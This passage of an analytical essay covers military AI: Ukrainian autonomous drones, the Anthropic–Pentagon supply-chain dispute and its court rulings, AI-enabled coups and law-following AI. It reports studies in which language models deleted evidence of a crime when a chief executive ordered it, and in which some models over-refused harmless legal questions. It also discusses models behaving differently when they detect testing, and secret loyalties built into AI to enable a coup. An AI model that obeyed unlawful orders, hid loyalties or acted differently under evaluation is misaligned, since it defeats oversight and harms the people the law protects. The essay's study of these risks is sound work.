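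Cost gives units another reason to adopt the technology. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says that its guidance module adds 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's price and makes it two to five times as likely to hit. On those figures, the cost per hit falls by between

1 − 1.2 ÷ 2 = 40 per cent and 1 − 1.1 ÷ 5 = 78 per cent.

These are a seller's claims, but even the lower one would persuade most commanders.

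The evidence is much weaker for Ukrainian drones that choose their own targets. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, said Ukraine had used one in Crimea, and adds that the drone was not in mass production. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no link to their operators had flown at Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier and attacked whatever they recognised. Operators who later inspected the area with other drones found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. McAuliffe doubts that drones programmed in advance selected their targets, but they could have done so under the definition used in Geneva if people programmed only a category of target.

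| What the drones reportedly did | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones finish attacks on targets that a person marked | The defence ministry, manufacturers and a named analyst in a combat regiment; no public count |
| A Ukrainian drone chose its own targets in Crimea | A statement by Fedorov |
| Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers near Bakhmut | One named engineer's account |
| A Russian drone chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians | Wreckage with no antenna for an operator, and software that investigators could read |

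The strongest evidence of autonomous targeting concerns a Russian weapon, because Ukrainian investigators had its wreckage and its computer was not encrypted. Nobody has published similar evidence about a Ukrainian drone. If a unit broke the ministry's ban, officials in Kyiv might have trouble finding out, because a drone that chooses its own target can look identical to one that does not, and it usually destroys itself in the attack.

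The line may also blur without anyone deciding to cross it. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks operators will be needed for years, but describes them guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for its target by itself. This is the second version of the strait attack. The expert considers this safer than full autonomy, since a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might go wrong and threaten friendly troops or civilians. Under the ministry's rule, whether the attack is allowed should depend on the difference between this and ordinary last-mile guidance.

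This authority shows little sign of returning to people. Jamming has continued and the ministry is promoting AI guidance, partly so that one operator can handle several drones. As with Hegseth's counter-drone rules, civilians wanted the change, so officers were not escaping civilian control. The argument from consent is somewhat weaker, though, because Ukraine could not hold elections under martial law and voters could not remove the leaders who made these choices. When Zelensky dismissed Fedorov, the minister most closely associated with drones, thousands of people protested for weeks.

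### The "Army of Robots"

Fedorov returned as a private entrepreneur on 26 September 2026, when he launched the "Army of Robots" at a technology conference in Lviv, an initiative to develop machines that take over the infantry's most dangerous work. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and an assault without infantry to succeed within a year, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*, reports a target price of $10,000 to $20,000 per robot and a stated need for tens of thousands.

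Today's machines are far from this. At the launch, Fedorov illustrated the plan with an AI-generated film of robots doing work that is still too complicated for Ukraine's current ones (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*). Even in well-publicised assaults by uncrewed ground vehicles, soldiers have had to move in afterwards to hold the position. The first humanoids would have simpler jobs, such as reloading a machine gun or changing a battery.

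It is unclear how much these robots would decide for themselves. The film's narrator promises that people will control them from a safe distance, but Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026), citing the news site Ukrainska Pravda, reports that the humanoids are meant to operate autonomously alongside drones and other uncrewed weapons. Where jamming is heavy, a robot that depends on a person's instructions may stop, so there will be pressure towards autonomy here too. A robot holding a trench would also meet wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender, whom the law protects. If its link had failed, it would have to recognise them without help.

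Fedorov no longer holds an office with the power to approve such a machine. He has not identified the organisation behind the project, which plans to invest in companies, develop its own technology and test it with the military. Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, head of the American software company Palantir, is the first lead investor in Fedorov's related fund. The defence ministry's ban on fully autonomous operation nominally covers whatever these companies supply, but a combat trial can come before formal approval for service, and a brigade short of infantry has good reason to volunteer for one. Unless the ministry decides who may authorise such trials, a private company and a local commander could agree between themselves to deploy the first robot that attacks a person.

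## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier may set limits

In Ukraine, a company could help put an autonomous weapon into battle before the defence ministry had approved it, but in the United States, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's civilian leaders answered that a supplier had no right to limit lawful military operations, and in March 2026 they shut Anthropic out of defence work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the law allowed this.

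### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). As of April 2026 there was no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about possible future use.

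Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The military terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its in-house AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of those terms. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

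Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the Pentagon's directive, the under secretary is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins. Michael was therefore bargaining over a use of AI that he might later have to assess.

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive later asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's role in an operation that press reports identified as the Maduro raid. Michael took the question as a challenge to the military's use of Claude. Lin found nothing in the government's file to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to what had been done.

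Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a risk implied that it endangered national security, while invoking the act implied that national security depended on it.

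Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

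On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The notices reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

### What each side feared

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He objected that Anthropic's terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later court declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

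That is the most troubling allegation against Anthropic. If Claude guided the munitions in the strait example, the task group's commander might need permission at midnight from a company executive whom no voter or minister could remove. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. An offer to consider exceptions also gives the buyer more freedom than a flat prohibition, although a commander could hardly rely on it in an emergency.

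Amodei argued in the emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences a mistake might have. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In his public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

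### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in the California court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case. The two orders concerned different designations and both stood, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the refusal undid Lin's injunction.

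Lin gave final judgment on 27 August. The law at issue lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Anthropic could not alter, shut down or observe a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and its limits on military use existed only in the contract. Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

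The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions make no difference.

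Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after installation. The majority thought Anthropic's control over training and possible updates was enough without that claim. It reasoned that a company able to train its limits into a model might cause a defence system to "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Katsas also pointed to Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. Lin had examined one of these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

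Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a security risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Henderson thought Anthropic fit the definition, the opposite of what she argued.

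| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, one designation | The other designation |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
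| Was a hearing needed beforehand? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Unlawful, apart from some agencies' limited steps | Lawful |

The wording of the two laws explains how the courts could reject one designation and leave the other in place. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive on Anthropic's part. But the wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about the government's motive. The majority had some good evidence for its view, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and Hegseth had threatened the designation unless the company accepted the clause. However, Michael's memorandum lists hostile press statements among the reasons the risk had grown, and a dispute over one clause doesn't explain an order to cut off all of Anthropic's trade with military contractors. Lin's account fits the whole set of measures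 better, though the majority's is more plausible for the one designation it reviewed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

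Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors cannot use it in their work for the Pentagon. Other agencies can still buy it. The exclusion has been less complete than the rhetoric suggested. Lin cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### What OpenAI accepted

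OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept its red lines, including one against directing autonomous weapons. The clause it published is narrower, barring the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

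The Pentagon's directive generally requires human judgement but not human control of each attack. If the reviewers had approved munitions guided by an OpenAI model, the midnight activation in the strait would therefore probably have complied with OpenAI's contract. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it. OpenAI said that loosening the directive later would not weaken the contract's limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. However, those rules were already permissive.

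OpenAI's technical conditions may restrict the Pentagon more. The company agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, kept control of its safety software, and arranged for staff with security clearances to stay involved. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a distant data centre, but while the link works, the model could sort camera images or choose where the munitions should search.

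In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in the deal "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the published clause does leave the limit on weapons to the Pentagon's own policy. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also cause problems for OpenAI. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, safety software that blocks them might count too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the majority's reading could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The Pentagon is unlikely to use this power against a supplier it has good relations with. That is one reason to worry about the power, because a company's security status could then depend on how well it gets on with the secretary.

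### How a state controls expertise it does not own

Governments have long depended on private companies' weapons expertise. In 1946 the United States dealt with this by taking ownership of the material for atomic bombs and barring private patents on atomic weapons. Companies still ran many of the plants, but as contractors for a state monopoly. By contrast, the same AI models serve banks, hospitals and armies, and the best of them belong to companies for which the Pentagon is one customer among many.

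In *The Market for Force* (2005), the political scientist Deborah Avant separately examines how hiring private military companies affects a state's military capability, who influences the use of force, and whether that use still fits accepted values. A government can become militarily stronger while having less say over how force is used. These distinctions are also useful for thinking about AI suppliers, though Anthropic sells software and does not send anyone to fight.

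A supplier's influence depends heavily on when it can refuse. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Other companies took over the work. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet. The attack was already planned, and Ukraine had no substitute ready. The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023.

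Anthropic's position was closer to Google's. The military had known about the two limits from the start and, as far as outsiders can tell, had not yet wanted to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. Hegseth said there were many other suppliers. But Claude was already on classified networks, and replacing a model that staff rely on takes months. A limit that doesn't affect officials when they sign a contract can constrain them later if they build their plans around the product.

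Feaver's theory of the employer and the agent helps separate open refusal from hidden refusal. A supplier that announces beforehand what it will not do isn't shirking, because the government can hire someone else. Secretly changing a model to obstruct the Pentagon would be shirking, and much harder to catch. Michael feared secret changes but had evidence only of open refusal. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. Testing should catch most open restrictions, but it may miss a hidden flaw in Claude or in any rival's model.

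Money also explains why the Pentagon chose the designation, a harsher measure than cancelling the contract. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and the National Law Review notes that the appeals court cited reports valuing Anthropic at over $900 billion, so cancellation would hardly have hurt the company. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 by scaring off other customers. The designation therefore gave the government far more bargaining power than its own purchases did.

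### Does civilian control support the Pentagon?

Trump, Hegseth and Michael all presented the dispute as a matter of who commands. Katsas ended similarly, writing that it was up to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the danger of a model that refuses against that of a model that picks the wrong targets. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the passage. The argument from consent supports this view, because voters can remove a president who deploys autonomous weapons recklessly but have no such power over Amodei.

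But this establishes who decides whether American forces will use such weapons, and does not oblige any particular company to help make them. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, but objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei had said he would rather help the Pentagon stop using Anthropic's products than change the terms, which comes close to turning down the business. So the two sides disagreed less about whether a company may refuse than about what the government may do to a company that refuses.

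Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) considers the designation obviously punitive but questions whether it punishes speech. It gives the hypothetical example of a company that sells the National Park Service humane wolf traps so that rangers can relocate the animals. If the company forbade the service to use the traps for killing, the restriction would look more like a condition of sale than an opinion. The comparison supports the D.C. Circuit's position on free speech, although it would still be odd to call the trap-maker a threat to national security.

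Amodei's claim that the models are too unreliable is technical, and officials can test it without deciding who ought to rule. Suppose each of the eight munitions in the strait uses a model to recognise launchers and examines 50 harmless vehicles during the night. If the model wrongly accepts one harmless vehicle in 1,000, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

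To bring that below 1 per cent, the model would have to misidentify no more than about one vehicle in 40,000. These figures are invented, and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes together, but the calculation does show what kind of evidence would settle the matter. In 1948 Norris Bradbury made a similar case for keeping atomic bombs away from soldiers who could not yet maintain them, and his case weakened as the soldiers learned. Amodei's objection should likewise weaken as models improve. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and better test results would not resolve that objection.

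Congress could have prevented much of the dispute. "All lawful uses" is a broad permission because few laws cover the subject, and the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. If the Senate committee's proposed rules on human judgement became law, every supplier would have the same minimum limit and none would need to negotiate its own. This gap in the law weakens Hegseth's claim to speak for the voters, whose representatives have never voted on whether an AI model may choose targets, but it does not give a company authority to write the rules for the armed forces.

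Civilian control, in its usual sense, was never in danger, because no officer had disobeyed a civilian. Hegseth, Michael and Anthropic's executives are all civilians. Officers must obey lawful orders because they have joined the chain of command, whereas a company must do only what it has agreed to or what the law requires. Some former civilian heads of the services and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in court, so at least some people who had spent their careers under civilian control did not see the company as a threat to it.

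Civilians' right to be wrong gives Hegseth, as defence secretary, a strong claim to decide which models are approved for military service. If he doubts that a model will work in battle, he can keep it out of weapons, but the principle does not let him forbid a contractor to buy Claude for its payroll department. The Pentagon could protect its commanders through a contract that requires the supplier to disclose every restriction before delivery, lets the military test for undisclosed ones, and gives the company no say over individual operations. A company that disliked those terms could decline to sell before anyone had built a weapon around its model.

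## Machines that could refuse an order

The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion worried that a model might fail to act when needed, but armies require soldiers to refuse some orders. American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk, but they must refuse a plainly criminal one, such as an order to shoot prisoners. After Israeli border police shot dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956, an Israeli court held that soldiers must disobey an obviously illegal order, which it described as having a black flag flying over it.

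This duty mainly protects prisoners and civilians in war, but it can also protect a constitution. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Many soldiers at the building moved slowly and avoided using force, and within about three hours the members had voted to end martial law.

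Soldiers can also refuse to help officers overthrow a government. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle forbade soldiers to obey the generals. Many conscripts heard his broadcast on transistor radios and stopped cooperating, and the revolt collapsed within days.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. If machines do that work and obey whoever heads the institution that deploys them, a leader needs very few willing people. Machines might also have secret loyalties, built in during development and hidden until the coup.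 Finally, a small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a takeover with capabilities nobody else could match.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case and identifies three groups who might turn an automated army against a country's institutions: foreign enemies, people at the companies that build it, and those already in power. It calls a seizure of power by the last group a "self-coup", which is what Yoon attempted.

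If Yoon's orders had gone straight to machines, Kwak's inaction would have made no difference. Generals with an obedient automated force would have had nothing to fear from de Gaulle's broadcast either. But if the government had held the codes that the machines recognised, it could have cancelled the generals' authority immediately. The same arrangement would have made Yoon's self-coup easier, because machines that obey only the president protect the government from its officers but leave everyone else exposed to the president.

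Obedient machines complicate the case for civilian control. In Feaver's theory the ideal agent always does what civilians want, and a machine could come closer to that than any officer. But the "right to be wrong" that Feaver gives civilians covers only lawful orders, and he could assume that some officers would refuse unlawful ones. In a force of 1,000 soldiers, 1,000 people might refuse, but if 20 operators control 50 machines each, only 20 people might, and the leader can choose them.

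Today's autonomous weapons could not carry out such a coup. A loitering munition can destroy a radar, but it cannot guard a parliament or arrest anybody, and even Ukraine's ground robots need soldiers to hold what they take. However, a leader would only have to replace enough soldiers that the rest could not resist.

People are also an unreliable safeguard. Many coups have succeeded because soldiers obeyed, and the police at Kafr Qasim mostly did as they were told. A well-designed machine might refuse more consistently than they did.

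### Machines that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents with government power should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything at a computer that a human expert can. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps their boss and they expect to get away with it.

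*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the danger of AI agents obeying illegal orders with a story set in 2032. A president facing electoral defeat orders military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. A soldier who received that order would have a duty to refuse it and good reason to fear prison for obeying. Software can't be imprisoned, so its designers would have to build in the restraint that fear of punishment gives people. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want governments to verify that restraint before giving an agent any power.

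The proposal would help prevent both kinds of coup, because neither the president nor the generals would have final authority over the agents. It also partly avoids Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic, since elected legislators, rather than a company, write most of the law.

Not every weapon could refuse an order. The Harpy, for example, has no way to judge who launched it or why. For such weapons, the refusal would have to come from the software that passes on orders, plans attacks or loads a munition's settings. When a munition breaks off an attack because its sensor cannot identify the target with enough certainty, it is making a decision about one object under an order already accepted, not refusing the order.

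Language models can already answer many questions about the relevant law correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asked when a unit may attack a target if 15 civilians are likely to die. The models' average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. None refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, but the researchers had screened out violent wording, which real orders would contain. Refusals tended to cluster in serious matters such as the treatment of detainees. Some models refused questions about weapons control status, apparently because words like "engage" triggered their safety training.

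A model may know a rule and still break it when ordered to. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at a fictional bank and told them to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed an employee finding evidence of fraud, meeting the chief executive in the basement and then writing that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

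Rivasseau ran the test ten times on each of 16 models. Four models never deleted the messages, while the other twelve did so in at least half of their runs. In total, the models deleted the messages in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first explicitly described the evidence of a crime.

The test was set in a company and its instructions pushed the models hard towards obedience, so it is weak evidence of how often a military system would obey an unlawful order. It does show that obedience depends heavily on training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, while its later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. A government could therefore probably buy either a system that obeys unlawful orders or one that follows the law, and a leader planning a self-coup would choose the first.

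*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the proposal is technically feasible as well as legally sound. One reason for doubt is that a model might obey the law only when it appears to be being tested. Rivasseau acknowledges that models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated, which could have affected these results too.

### Who decides what is unlawful

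A machine that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake. Suppose a command system refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones, and that one order in 10,000 is unlawful. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about one unlawful order and

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

lawful ones. The figures are invented, but unlawful orders are rare in any decent army, so even an accurate system would be wrong in most of its refusals. Commanders would come to treat a refusal as a fault and demand an override. If the person who gave the order holds the override, the machine no longer restrains that person. If someone else holds it, that person has a veto over the commander.

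Someone also has to decide beforehand what the machine will treat as unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They lean toward having the agent predict what a court would decide. That works badly for military orders, because many of the rules that bind a president never come before a court.

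No court had ruled on whether the American boat strikes were lawful, for example, so a machine built to predict court rulings would have had little basis for a prediction. A machine that followed the executive's interpretation would have fired, but it would also obey any future president whose lawyers approved a self-coup. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require the executive's machines to reject the president's interpretation.

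If judges have the final word, a single judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every machine at once. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges should settle such disputes. This would spread the power more widely, but a panel could hardly meet in the roughly six hours that Yoon's martial law lasted.

Machines might refuse orders more uniformly than people do. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether a law-following AI should read a statute by its wording or by its purpose. A thousand soldiers would give different answers, and a few would probably get it right, whereas a thousand copies of one program would all give the same answer. The workshop report also warns that people often object to perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and that automation could give rarely enforced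 rules effects that legislators never intended.

These difficulties favour having a legislature write, in advance, a short list of orders that machines must always refuse. The list could include orders to use force against the legislature, the courts or the officials who count votes. It would clearly have covered Yoon's alleged order but not the boat strikes, so people would still have to argue about the strikes and take responsibility for them. A short list would let some unlawful orders through, but it would cause far fewer mistaken refusals than a machine that tried to apply all of the law.

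Even a perfect list would not help when an order is lawful but based on false information. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control helped to prevent nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI can leave room for such disobedience. A law-following machine that relied on the satellite warning might not have flagged a retaliatory strike as unlawful.

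### Keys, inspectors and human guards

Governments could also divide the power to command. Machines would act on certain orders only if several offices had approved them with separate digital keys, much as some nuclear procedures require more than one person's consent. The table assumes that each key holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 10 per cent chance of joining a coup, independently of the others:

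| Keys needed | Chance that a lawful order fails for lack of keys | Chance that enough holders join a coup |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 19% | 1% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring three keys out of five seems to solve both problems, but only if the holders are independent. The president appoints and can dismiss the defence secretary and the under secretaries, so if Pentagon officials held all five keys, the president might control them all. An attack on the capital could also kill several holders at once. Members of Congress would be more independent, but giving them a say over individual orders would probably conflict with the constitution's separation of powers, as the *Chadha* ruling suggests.

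The keys also raise a democratic objection, because an unelected official could use one to block a lawful order from an elected leader. This risk is easier to accept if the keys cover only the use of armed machines inside the country and changes to the list of people the machines obey. The midnight activation in the strait would then need no extra signature, since no one can overthrow their own government by attacking radars on a foreign coast.

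Keys do not protect against a secret loyalty, because a machine that has one may ignore them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want outsiders to inspect military AI, and governments to buy it from several suppliers so that one corrupted system cannot control the whole force. Inspectors can fairly easily check whether deployed software is the version they tested, but establishing how it would behave during a coup attempt is much harder. The people best able to judge often work for the suppliers, and secrecy keeps many of the others out. The government also appoints the inspectors, so a leader planning a coup could start by replacing them. Giving inspectors fixed terms and a duty to report to the legislature would make it harder to replace them quietly.

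The simplest remedy is to keep people in the posts where refusing an order matters most. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of broad bans on government AI because useful services would be lost, governments may need trusted AI to oversee other AI, and rival states would use AI anyway. These are good arguments about intelligence analysis or missile defence, but they apply much less to the troops stationed around a parliament. Those troops rarely have to react at machine speed, and replacing them with robots would not deter any foreign army.

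### What self-awareness would change

Some people imagine that a sufficiently advanced combat machine would become self-aware and exercise a soldier's judgement. Keith Laumer's Bolo stories, which began in 1960, are about enormous self-aware tanks with a strong sense of honour. In "The Last Command" (1967), blasting at a construction site wakes a Bolo buried decades earlier. It takes the explosions for an enemy attack and heads for the nearby city. An elderly veteran who once commanded it persuades it to stop.

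Laumer's machine can report its own damage in detail, and Laumer clearly wants the reader to think it has feelings, but it does not know that the war is over. The story works as a thought experiment because it separates three abilities that the term "self-aware" combines.

Monitoring one's own state is the most ordinary of these abilities. Guided missiles have tested their own circuits for decades, and a munition can estimate the error in its own position reading. Language models can do something similar to a limited extent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence of self-monitoring, but the ability is too unreliable to trust with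 a weapon.

A machine understands its situation if it has an accurate picture of its surroundings and its own part in them. Such a machine would recognise that a truce had begun, or that the order to close a road was part of a coup. Understanding does not guarantee good conduct, however. In Rivasseau's test, many models understood from a handful of messages that the chief executive had attacked an employee, and then helped him hide it. A battlefield is also much harder to understand than a few written messages. Johns and colleagues supplied the facts in their questions, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had to work out whether the aircraft above them was climbing.

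A machine is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that machine. No accepted evidence shows that any current weapon or language model is conscious. Scientists disagree about what consciousness requires and have no agreed test for it. A model trained on human writing can describe fear convincingly whether or not it feels any, so its own account is weak evidence. Lindsey's results are also inconclusive on this question.

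Better self-monitoring could justify delegating more authority to commanders. If a munition reliably broke off its attack whenever its navigation became doubtful, a defence ministry might let a task group's commander activate it for six hours instead of one.

Better understanding would matter more, because it could supply some of the judgement that the strait's commander gives up at midnight. A munition that understood what a truce meant might not need to be recalled. But a system that understands its situation may also recognise when inspectors are watching. The abilities that would make it safer to let a captain activate the weapon would therefore also make it more important to test the weapon independently first.

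Consciousness would not entitle a machine to decide on its own deployment, since soldiers are conscious and do not choose their wars. A machine also would not need feelings to refuse an order, because O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal depends on how an agent behaves, whatever its mental state. But a conscious loitering munition would be a being built to die in its first attack. Whether a country may make such a weapon is a moral question on which officers have no special expertise, so elected legislators should decide whether to approve it for service.
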